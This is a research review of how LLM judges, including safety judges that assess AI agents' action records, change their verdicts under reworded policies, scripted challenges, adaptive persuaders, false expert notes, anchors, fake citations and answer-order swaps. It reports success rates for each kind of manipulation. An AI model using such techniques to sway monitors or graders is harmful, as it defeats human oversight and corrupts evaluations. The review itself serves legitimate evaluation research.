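Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used newer judges and measured how much their verdicts varied without a push. The judges read records of AI agents' actions, along with a six-point safety policy, and decided whether each agent had acted safely. One point forbids sharing a user's data without authorisation.

In some edits, Weng and colleagues changed the policy's wording but not its meaning. They turned active sentences into passive ones, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each edit preserved the policy in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerated. Other edits added irrelevant notes, such as version numbers and audit times.

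They also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one that covered the same six points. Judges had to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. The swap changes the standard that the judge should apply, so it isn't a push, but it does show how the judges behave when their verdicts should change.

Weng and colleagues identified ambiguous records using human labels from the ASSEBench dataset. Each record has one label assigned under strict rules and one under lenient rules, and it is clear if the two match and ambiguous if they differ. This avoids the circularity in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, which defined ambiguity by disagreement among the judges themselves.

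| Judge | Lenient policy: clear / ambiguous | Same meaning, new wording: clear / ambiguous | Irrelevant notes: clear / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% / 70.0% | 2.7% / 3.8% | 9.3% / 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% / 34.0% | 3.3% / 4.0% | 3.3% / 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% / 78.0% | 3.7% / 3.3% | 4.0% / 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% / 50.0% | 21.5% / 25.9% | 2.7% / 2.0% |

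The figures are flip rates. In the middle column, Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which verdicts differed between identical runs. Gemini's figures in that column are high because unreadable replies count as flips. Without those replies, its rate for clear records is about 6.5%.

The lenient policy flipped more ambiguous records than clear ones for every judge, as expected, since ambiguous records are defined as those that people label differently under strict and lenient rules. More surprisingly, the judges also changed their verdicts on 30–68% of the clear records, which people labelled the same under both sets of rules. Part of the reason may be that Weng and colleagues' two policies were further apart than the rules the human labellers used.

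When only the wording changed, clear and ambiguous records flipped at almost the same rate. For the three judges without unreadable replies, the two rates differed by between 0.4 points in one direction and 1.1 points in the other. This seems to contradict the logistic model, in which an equal push flips more borderline items than clear ones. Either the new wording pushed harder on clear records, or the records people disagree about are not the ones that are borderline for the judges.

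The second explanation seems more likely, because the judges mostly flipped on different records. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the records where at least one did. If the same records were borderline for every judge, the overlap should be larger.

Consistent verdicts across repeated runs can also hide a judge's uncertainty. Weng and colleagues set the judges' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output each time. A judge that gives "safe" a probability of 51% will therefore usually return the same verdict as one that gives it 99%.

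In one case, an agent had republished a public-health article, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict in three identical runs, with no sign that it was fragile. But it changed its verdict to "unsafe" both when Weng and colleagues replaced words in the policy with synonyms and when they moved the exceptions to the front. Its stated reasons concerned copyright, which it hadn't raised when it judged the same record safe under a passive-voice version of the policy.

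Weng and colleagues put the most emphasis on the share of flips that occurred on clear records under edits that kept the meaning. Depending on the judge, this was 18–43% of all flips in the rewording tests, which also included edits that slightly changed the policy's force or emphasis. Moving exceptions to the front might reasonably draw attention to them, and the range is 15–34% without the edits that did this.

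The share of flips that fell on clear records under edits that kept the meaning depends heavily on the mix of records. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled records were clear, compared with two thirds of Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's. Three of the five types of edit kept the meaning, so if flips had fallen evenly across records and edits, the share would have been 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for the other two. The actual shares were 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek, so only DeepSeek reached the share expected from an even spread.

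In normal use, most flips would be on clear records because there are more of them. Only about 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous, so 1,000 typical records would include about 900 clear ones. At Claude Haiku's flip rates, rewording the instructions would flip about 30 of the clear records and 4 of the ambiguous ones. A human reviewer who saw only the ambiguous records would therefore miss most of the flips.

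The irrelevant notes fully count as pushes, and their results give slightly more support to the view that judges are easiest to push on borderline cases. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones, but the groups are small. DeepSeek flipped on 6 of 150 clear records and 4 of 50 ambiguous ones. The flips also include ordinary variation between runs, which for DeepSeek was 5.0%, the same as its overall flip rate with the notes.

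Across the four judges, 35 of these 43 flips were from safe to unsafe, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues mostly found with their additions. Extra text in the instructions doesn't make judges lenient in general, so the stated consequences, or the description of the evaluation that came with them, probably mattered.

A stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, did better. New wording with the same meaning changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same instructions did, while the lenient policy flipped 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues still rate the judge "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips were on clear records under harmless edits. But if rewording adds no flips beyond run-to-run variation, those flips are probably noise.

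### Ratings and exam marks

Rewording also affects scores on a scale. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, with two versions of the instructions for each item and two runs of each version. They could then compare agreement between the two versions with agreement between identical runs.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. (The other tasks were checking facts, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses.)

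The five-point scale may explain some of the instability in coherence ratings, because it has four thresholds and more summaries are close to one of them. It can't explain all of it, because coherence remained the least stable task when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories. The choice of items may also have made the passage task more stable, since one passage was fully relevant and a human assessor had rejected the other, so most choices should have been easy. The pattern fits the idea that close calls are easier to push, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of closeness.

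*The Coin Flip Judge?* found larger effects in a much smaller test of choices between two answers. Two judges considered ten questions under two versions of the instructions, 20 times each, and the answer that won most often changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. This may overstate judges' sensitivity in clearer cases, since the same judges scored the two answers almost equally in many of the paper's comparisons.

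Persuasive phrases inside the work being judged can also raise its score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this with mathematical solutions in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, but every solution they tested was wrong, so their experiment can't compare levels of quality.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested much harsher instructions for marking exams. Language models marked the programming exams of 570 students. Two people had also marked each exam out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers then added a preamble telling the model to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that didn't run correctly.

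With this preamble, the average error of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 3.54 to 5.17. Errors were much larger among the 17 models with downloadable weights. Fourteen of them averaged errors of at least 8 points, and two of those gave essentially every student zero.

Most of the damage came from the instructions about minimum scores and partial credit, not from the harsh tone. The ban on partial credit contradicted the marking scheme, so the preamble partly changed the standard as well as pushing the judge. Taken literally, the preamble should lower the marks of flawed work and leave perfect work alone. But a model that gives everyone zero takes the most points from the best work. A student who deserves 33 loses 33, while one who deserves 8 loses only 8. Strong work then looks easiest to push because it has the most points to lose.

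On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble reduced the average error of 7 of the 17 downloadable models, because most of them had been marking too generously with neutral instructions. Habibullah and colleagues warn against mistaking this for robustness. The preamble still moved those models' marks, but towards the human ones.

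## Experiments that challenge the judge or feed it a false note

Rewording the instructions changes only a few per cent of most judges' verdicts. Researchers have changed far more by disputing a verdict after the judge gives it, or by falsely telling the judge in advance what somebody else concluded. These methods better test whether verdicts on clear items are stable, because a verdict that stays the same when the instructions are reworded may still change when someone disputes it.

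### Arguing with nine judges

Meta's *Jagged Judges*, from August 2026, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks. The judges decided whether chatbot answers were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether an AI had written a text, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. They made each judgment once as a two-way verdict and once on a scale from 1 to 5.

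The researchers recorded each judge's verdict and then tried to change it. In the mildest tests, they repeated the request, added a random string to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. In scripted challenges, they expressed doubt, offered a counterargument, cited an expert, or claimed that three reviewers disagreed with the judge, and continued for ten turns. In the strongest test, another language model read the conversation so far and tailored each new challenge to it.

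The mechanical tests changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The paper's headline figures are 25–71% for scripted challenges and 62–91% for the adaptive persuader, but these ranges show variation across tasks, not judges. The 25–71% range matches the results for two-way tasks under the invented consensus, the strongest script. The 62–91% range counts an item as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded.

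A single challenge flipped 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, averaged over the scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge in the mechanical tests, at 2%, yet sustained pressure flipped 44% of its verdicts.

Some of these challenges can give the judge relevant information as well as pressure it. Unlike a mere expression of doubt, a counterargument may point to a real flaw in the work, so a judge that changes its verdict in response could be judging correctly.

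### Items that had already split the judges

The best predictor of which items would flip was how much the nine judges had disagreed about them beforehand. For each task and kind of pressure, the researchers correlated the size of the majority with how often the item flipped. All 84 correlations were negative, so items with narrower majorities flipped more, and their average magnitude was 0.59. A single judge's consistency was a weaker predictor. Its average correlation with flipping was 0.42 when measured over repeated requests and 0.37 when measured by swapping the order of the arguments.

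Human disagreement points the same way. The invented consensus flipped 26.6% of two-way safety verdicts on items that human annotators had labelled unanimously, and 37.0% on items that had split them two to one. (Weng and colleagues also used human labels, but in their rewording tests clear and ambiguous records flipped about equally often.)

Items that look borderline flip more under argument, but they would also do so if the argument pushed every item equally. To show that borderline items are especially easy to push, the researchers would need to know each item's pass rate without the argument, and ten repeated runs at temperature zero reveal little about that rate.

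Closeness to the cut-off also can't fully explain which items flipped, because different kinds of pressure flipped different items. The counterargument and the claimed expert mostly flipped the same ones (a correlation of 0.69), as expected, since both drew on the same prepared arguments. Mild doubt and the invented consensus overlapped much less (0.36), and the adaptive persuader's correlations with the other kinds were only 0.33–0.40. If closeness to the cut-off alone decided what flips, these correlations should be higher, although random variation would lower them somewhat.

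### Does strong pressure reach the clear items too?

For most of the datasets in *Jagged Judges*, the researchers deliberately chose hard items. To see how much this mattered, they repeated one task, two-way safety verdicts on WildGuard, with 100 items drawn at random:

| Kind of pressure | Flips on hard items | Flips on an ordinary sample | Difference (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
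| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% | −8.4 | −0.47 |
| Counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% | −5.3 | −0.41 |
| Claimed expert | 20.3% | 12.4% | −7.9 | −0.59 |
| Invented consensus | 29.0% | 16.3% | −12.7 | −0.74 |
| Mixture of these | 28.2% | 19.6% | −8.6 | −0.48 |
| Adaptive persuader | 69.7% | 70.3% | +0.6 | +0.03 |

The judge's verdicts flipped less often on the ordinary sample under every scripted challenge, but the adaptive persuader flipped them equally often on both samples. The shape of the logistic curve doesn't explain this, because the persuader would have flipped about 57% of verdicts on the ordinary sample if the average log-odds difference in the other rows had held.

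Strong pressure seems to remove the advantage of clear items, but the evidence is weak. The check covers one dataset and one scale. With 100 items in each sample, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 6.5 points, so chance could have hidden a real gap of ten points.

The samples also differ in their mix of responses, not only in difficulty. About 80% of the ordinary sample was harmless, while the hard sample consisted of responses that complied with adversarial requests. A persuader may find it easier to make a harmless response look dangerous than the reverse. If so, this difference would add flips to the ordinary sample and hide any advantage its clear items still had in resisting persuasion.

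Items with larger majorities probably remain harder to flip under the adaptive persuader, the strongest pressure, although many of them flip anyway. Among the hard WildGuard items, the correlation between majority size and flipping was −0.65 under the persuader, almost as strong as under mild doubt (−0.68). Averaged over all tasks, its magnitude was 0.57 under the persuader and 0.65 under mild doubt. The correlation disappeared in only one task, rating political answers for hedging on the five-point scale.

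### What counts as a flip

The results on the five-point scale depend on the two-point rule for counting flips. *Jagged Judges* describes this rule as equivalent to crossing the midpoint for items that don't start there, but a fall from 5 to 3 also counts, even though it only reaches the midpoint.

The rule gives items that start at 3, the natural borderline cases, the fewest ways to flip. Under pressure to lower the score, an item at 5 flips if it lands on 3 or below, an item at 4 flips if it lands on 2 or below, and an item at 3 flips only if it falls to 1. A move from 3 to 2 doesn't count, even though it could settle an open decision. The graded results therefore probably understate how easy borderline items are to push.

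The correlations with prior disagreement were nonetheless almost as strong on the graded tasks, averaging 0.58 in size against 0.60 for two-way verdicts. But on a graded scale, judges can also agree that an item is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If nine judges all give it a 3, the counting rule makes it hard to flip. Part of the graded correlation could come from such cases.

Two-way verdicts also flip sooner:

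| Kind of pressure | Two-way, after 1 challenge | 1–5 scale, after 1 challenge | Two-way, after 10 | 1–5 scale, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 6.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of these | 21.7% | 8.5% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 10.2% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

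(The persuader's figures are lower than the headline range, apparently because they average over the three persuaders instead of counting a success by any of them.)

After one expression of doubt, the graded scale looks almost immune, partly because of the counting rule. As the challenges continue, small changes in score add up, and under the invented consensus the two formats end up almost equally easy to push. Stopping after one challenge would have made graded judges look much more robust than they are.

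The difference between moving a score and changing a decision is easier to see when judges score against a pass mark. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight older judges score 20 answers of decent quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judges also saw a random number below 4, presented as a "prior score", and a label calling the answer a revision.

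The extra lines lowered the small Llama-3.2-3B's scores by 0.25 points on average and its acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, presumably because more of its scores were close to the cutoff of 4. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the answer still passed.

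Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether scores fell mainly because they had started near the top. Among answers that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without a push, scores still fell in 50 of 60 combinations of judge and answer, by 0.23 points on average. After they adjusted for the judge and the type of task, the size of the shift was almost unrelated to the distance from the top. This is consistent with a push that has roughly the same effect across the upper part of the scale. The experiment included no weak work, so the effect there remains untested.

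### A false note before the judge starts

A judge that has already given a verdict may be less likely to change it when challenged. A note supplied before the judge begins avoids this effect because there is no earlier verdict. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), the small model Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitude of cities and then had a chance to reconsider. It changed 13.1% of its answers when its original choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

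Brown and colleagues gave four judges with tools a confident note from a supposed expert, which always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. The headline loss of up to 40% of correct verdicts is Claude Opus 4.7's average over five datasets, and results for individual judges and datasets vary much more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks (77%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 10 of 393 on the software repairs in SWE-Bench-Verified (3%). Sonnet had produced those repairs itself, so it may have been defending its own work.

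Opus's high accuracy did not protect it from false notes. It was the most accurate of the four judges without a note, at 76.3%, but the least accurate, at 47.0%, when notes contradicted only its correct verdicts.

Three people read 97 of the harmful flips and, by majority, attributed 73% to "over-trust", meaning that the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the note. In the case of the 200 database rows, the judge passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99 when there was no note. With the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then deferred to the expert. The item was clear by any ordinary standard, and the judge's high confidence gave no sign that a note could change its verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) also found that confidence fails to identify vulnerable verdicts.

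Other flips were on borderline items. In one, an agent had to name five East Asian instruments in a museum, and it called an erhu a "huqin", the name of the wider family. Without the note, the judge accepted this as close enough in two of three runs. With the note, it weighed the same facts differently and rejected the name in all three.

The two Claude judges flipped more often when they had investigated for longer, with correlations of about 0.2. Brown and colleagues read this as a sign that more effort doesn't help. But the judges weren't assigned a length of investigation, and they probably run more checks on difficult cases. If so, the correlation is weak evidence that difficult cases are easier to push.

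Stronger notes overturned more correct verdicts. Averaged over judges and datasets, a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned 11% of them, compared with 31% for the confident expert. As with the scripts and the persuader in *Jagged Judges*, stronger pressure changes some verdicts that weaker pressure does not.

### Right verdicts and wrong ones

In both experiments, most flips made the verdict worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56–63% of flips under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. Only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure had a statistically significant majority of flips toward the correct label.

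In Brown and colleagues' counts, the notes overturned 46% of wrong verdicts (477 of 1,041) and 25% of correct ones (730 of 2,876) across the four judges combined. Each judge also flipped wrong verdicts more often than correct ones. Still, 60% of all the flips were harmful, because 73% of the verdicts were correct to begin with, not because correct verdicts were easier to push.

Judges are more likely to be wrong on close cases, so the higher flip rate for wrong verdicts is some of the better evidence that shaky verdicts are easier to change. But a push of equal strength on every item would also produce that higher rate.

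It could also explain the rise to 70% under the persuader. If a push were strong enough to flip every verdict, the share of harmful flips would equal the judges' original accuracy. Weaker pushes mostly flip insecure verdicts, many of which are wrong, so their share of harmful flips is lower. The share should rise as pressure begins to flip verdicts that are both secure and right.

Telling a judge to ignore earlier reviews also makes it correct fewer of its mistakes. When told not to defer to them, Sonnet changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, down from 18%, but it also corrected just 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

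### Pushing towards fail and towards pass

Brown and colleagues also compared notes claiming failure with notes claiming success, counting only verdicts that had been right without them:

| Dataset | Correct passes overturned | Correct fails overturned | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61% | 34% | 1.1 |
| File tasks (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50% | 18% | 1.5 |
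| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53% | 14% | 1.9 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench-2.0) | 28% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench-Verified) | 21% | 36% | −0.8 |

Outside SWE-Bench-Verified, all four judges rejected good work more readily than they approved bad work. Opus and Qwen each lost 55% of their correct passes and 24% of their correct fails, and Sonnet lost 29% and 12%.

Judging by these results, a confident false note clearly affects more than borderline items. Otherwise, more than half of the correct passes on database tasks would have to be borderline, including runs like the one with 200 verified rows.

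The asymmetry is weaker evidence that judges are especially easy to push on good work, because an equal push can produce it if the judge starts out surer about bad work. Suppose a judge would pass a typical good run 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and fail a typical bad run 95% of the time (log-odds of −3 for a pass). A note that shifts the log-odds by 2.5 against the judge's initial verdict leaves both runs with a 38% chance of passing. It therefore overturns 62% of the passes and 38% of the fails, which is close to the result for database tasks. To match the largest gap in the table, the judge would have to fail the typical bad run about 98% of the time, which is still plausible.

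Good work can be expected to sit nearer the cut-off because a pass is harder to confirm than a fail. A judge can fail a run by pointing to one broken requirement, but a pass requires that nothing is wrong, and the judge could always have missed something. SWE-Bench-Verified, the exception, fits this account because its runs often include tests that the agent's repair has passed, which give the judge definite evidence of success. Brown and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the exception. The other is that the judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

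Comparing how often the three unpushed runs disagreed on good work and on bad work would help separate the two explanations. If the runs disagreed equally often on both, the equal-push explanation would be much harder to defend.

The direction of the flips also depends on the verdict format. Across the three sets of safety items in *Jagged Judges*, 49–61% of flips went towards "unsafe" when the judge gave a two-way verdict, compared with 22–37% when it rated the same items on a five-point scale. These are shares of all flips, so they partly reflect how many verdicts started on each side. Even so, if judges were generally inclined to condemn, that tendency should have appeared in both formats.

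A push towards a pass can do just as much damage if it comes from a source the judge has reason to trust. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw summaries of the old and new standards and, in some conditions, a line from an official-looking record. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the mention of the replacement from the record, so it wrongly listed the old standard as current.

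| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini spotted almost every fault on its own but missed nearly all of them when given one reassuring line. Its original verdicts were correct fails, the type that held up best in four of Brown and colleagues' five datasets.

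Deferring to the official record was more reasonable here than deferring was in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The summaries never stated that one standard had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer it, and an official record would normally be more reliable than that inference. When Shah and colleagues presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had started to miss, but they also again wrongly flagged some standards that were still in force.

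## Pairwise comparisons and near ties

When a judge compares two answers, the borderline items are near ties, where the answers are almost equal in quality. Swapping the order of the answers is an unusually clean way to push the judge, because the answers, the question and the instructions all stay the same.

### The order-swap test

In an order-swap test, the judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again with the answers in reverse order. If the winner changes, the judge has chosen the same position twice. Zheng and colleagues found strong order effects in all the judges they tested in 2023, and most of the judges favoured the first position.

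Running a comparison many times in each order separates the judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Suppose A wins 88 of 100 runs when it comes first and 50 of 100 when it comes second. Those rates are about 2 and 0 in log-odds. A preference for A raises both figures, while a preference for the first position raises the first figure and lowers the second. Half the sum, 1, is therefore the preference for A, and half the difference, also 1, is the preference for the first position. Without the position preference, A would win about 73% of the time.

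Most experiments run each order only once, which gives much less information. In this example, a single swap would change the winner half the time. The first slot would win twice in 44% of tests and the second slot twice in 6%. A judge that chose at random would also change the winner half the time, but its changed verdicts would split evenly between the slots. So the number of changed verdicts reflects both slot preference and randomness, and the direction of the changes helps to tell them apart.

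A judge's preference for its own answers is easy to confuse with a preference for whichever answer comes first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured "response A" on 21 of 29 questions and calls this a bias towards the first position. But the order of the answers was random, and GPT-4o-mini wrote every response A, so it may have preferred its own answers.

### Do order effects shrink as the gap grows?

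Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models. The judges compared each model with the chatbot Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and with a human on DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 picked the same winner whichever answer came first 82% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 57% of the time. Every judge was least consistent when the model and its opponent were evenly matched.

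The link between wide quality gaps and consistent verdicts is partly circular, because Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. They defined it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted a pair as half a win for each side if the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every model a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, regardless of the answers' quality. If a judge changes its verdict on 40% of pairs, the win rate must be between 20% and 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points.

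Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this problem by using human ratings. Six small LLM judges compared the readability of 200 school texts that teachers had ranked, and also compared 200 student essays that people had marked from 1 to 6. The table shows how often swapping the order changed the winner among the quarter of pairs that humans rated closest together and the quarter they rated furthest apart. It also shows how many of all the changed verdicts favoured the first slot.

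| Judge | Readability: closest / furthest | Favoured first slot | Essays: closest / furthest | Favoured first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% / 10% | 61% | 26% / 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% / 4% | 97% | 38% / 16% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% / 8% | 89% | 35% / 6% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% / 3% | 89% | 23% / 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% / 54% | 100% | 81% / 47% | 100% |
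| Gemma 3 12B | 43% / 4% | 99% | 22% / 5% | 86% |

All six judges changed their verdicts more often on pairs of essays with close marks. This holds even when pairs with identical marks are excluded, as verdicts changed more often for essays one mark apart than for essays at least two marks apart.

This is good evidence that near ties flip more often, but under the pairwise response curve, a constant slot preference would produce the same pattern. To show that near ties are especially easy to push, Brocai and Becker would have needed many runs in each order to calculate the slot preference separately for close and distant pairs.

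If a judge has no randomness, every verdict that changes when the answers swap slots is by definition a near tie for that judge, because the slot can decide the winner only if its effect outweighs the quality gap the judge finds between the answers. When the verdict changes on a pair that humans rated far apart, the judge must have rated the answers as close. Brocai and Becker interpret changed verdicts on such pairs this way, as real disagreements with people about quality.

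The slot preference also depends on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it almost always favoured the first slot on readability and the second on essays. Both Ministral models' preferences also reversed between tasks. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make judgments on another worse, but judging every pair in both orders works whichever slot the judge prefers.

Whether these flips matter depends on what the verdicts are for. Gemma 3 4B changed 78% of its readability verdicts and GPT-5.4-nano changed 22%, yet their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted the accuracy of the ranking (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly predicted it (0.25). Errors between near equals have little effect on a leaderboard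 because it combines many comparisons. They matter more when a single comparison decides which answer a user sees, because no other verdicts can correct it.

### Order effects in newer judges

The strongest evidence on current judges comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which compared how often verdicts changed after a swap with how often they changed when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 points for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

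These newer judges still changed some verdicts, but mostly on different items from one another, as in Weng and colleagues' rewording tests. When one judge changed its verdict after a swap, another did so on the same pair 14% of the time, compared with 9% for other pairs.

Some recent judges still have a slot preference. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Many of them are modified language models. Their order effects ranged from 8 to 24 points, larger than for any 2026 language model in the experiment. Brocai and Becker's small judges are also from recent model families.

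In late 2025, even the top models still failed as judges on roughly a quarter of difficult cases, according to Brocai and Becker's account of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). The paper also tested the consistency of 20 graduate students, but it gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could answer from memory. A changed verdict could therefore reflect disagreement between two people rather than an effect of order.

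### Near ties that change without a push

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared every pair of answers 50 times. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of runs that disagreed with the most common verdict. It was zero on 28% of questions for GPT-4o-mini and 34% for GPT-4.1-mini, but reached 46% and 56% on their least stable questions. (It can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.) The average flip rates of 13% and 14% describe few questions well, since the medians were only 4% and 6%.

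The paper also classes a question as hard if its flip rate is at least 10% and easy otherwise, so its finding that hard questions are far more unstable is circular. Knowledge and role-play questions were mostly stable, while coding, writing and reasoning questions were often unstable, but there were only two or three of each kind.

Making the judges choose their most probable output reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority verdict of several runs also helps. On average, one run matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%.

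### Wide gaps that a judge misses

LLM judges can miss a large difference in correctness. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) looked at pairs of mathematical answers in which exactly one was correct. The judges did well when the correct answer came from the generally stronger model, but their accuracy was often below 20% when it came from the weaker one.

The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly and that this misleads the judges. Another possible reason is that questions a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are probably unusual, and a judge with similar abilities to the strong model may make the same mistake on them. In either case, the judge sees a quality gap in favor of the wrong answer, so these errors may be quite stable. The results are old, and today's judges are much better at mathematics, but an order-swap test still can't detect an error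 that the judge makes in both orders.

### Irrelevant changes to the better answer

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for 12 biases with a framework called CALM. In one test, they added irrelevant details about one of the two assistants, such as its love of pasta. On average, these details changed the verdicts more when they were about the assistant that gave the high-quality answer.

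"High-quality" here means the better answer in a pair, so this result may not show that judges are easiest to push on strong work. Judges usually prefer the better answer already, so a push against it can change the winner, while a push against the worse answer mostly confirms the verdict. Answer order may also have contributed to the result, since CALM's published data always put the better answer first and Ye and colleagues don't report shuffling.

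Ye and colleagues also found more bias on user-preference data than on factual questions, and suggest this is because the answers to the factual questions differed more in quality. But they ran different tests on the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap. Judges could still be swayed on the supposedly clearer factual pairs. Rewriting those answers in an emotional tone changed 20–35% of verdicts, while irrelevant details changed 12–29% on the preference data.

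In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests. They shuffled the answers and added versions that put fake citations and padding on the better answer as well as the worse one. The note about food now made little difference. For the median 2026 language model, the verdict changed in 10% of cases when the note was about the better answer and in 8% when it was about the worse one. Compared with repeating the original prompt, the note changed at most 4 percentage points more verdicts for four of the five judges and 7 points more for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

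Other changes had much larger effects, as the median accuracy of the five judges shows:

| Change | Correct verdicts before | After changing the worse answer | After changing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |

CALM's test padded only the worse answer. The 2026 judges are biased against padding, so they look robust on this test, but the same padding on the better answer lowers their accuracy by 12 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the opposite bias, since padding the better answer made it more accurate.

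The citations are the best test of whether better answers are easier to push, because accuracy started far enough below 100% to move in both directions. Across the five judges, a citation on the better answer lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, and a citation on the worse answer raised it by 22. In a reanalysis of the published accuracies, however, the average shift against the cited answer was 1.5 in log-odds for better answers and 1.4 for worse ones, so the push was almost equally strong. Individual judges varied more, with GPT-6.1 Sol reacting more strongly to citations on worse answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash to citations on better ones.

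The emotional rewrites look like stronger evidence that judges are especially easy to push on good answers, but they may also have changed the quality of the answers. Rewriting the better answer lowered accuracy from 97% to 30%. An equally strong push on the worse answer would have left almost no errors, yet the judges still got about 1% wrong. However, both answers to each question were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" may lose that advantage, while an answer that was already muddled has less to lose. Without human ratings of the rewritten answers, we can't tell how many of these flips were mistakes.

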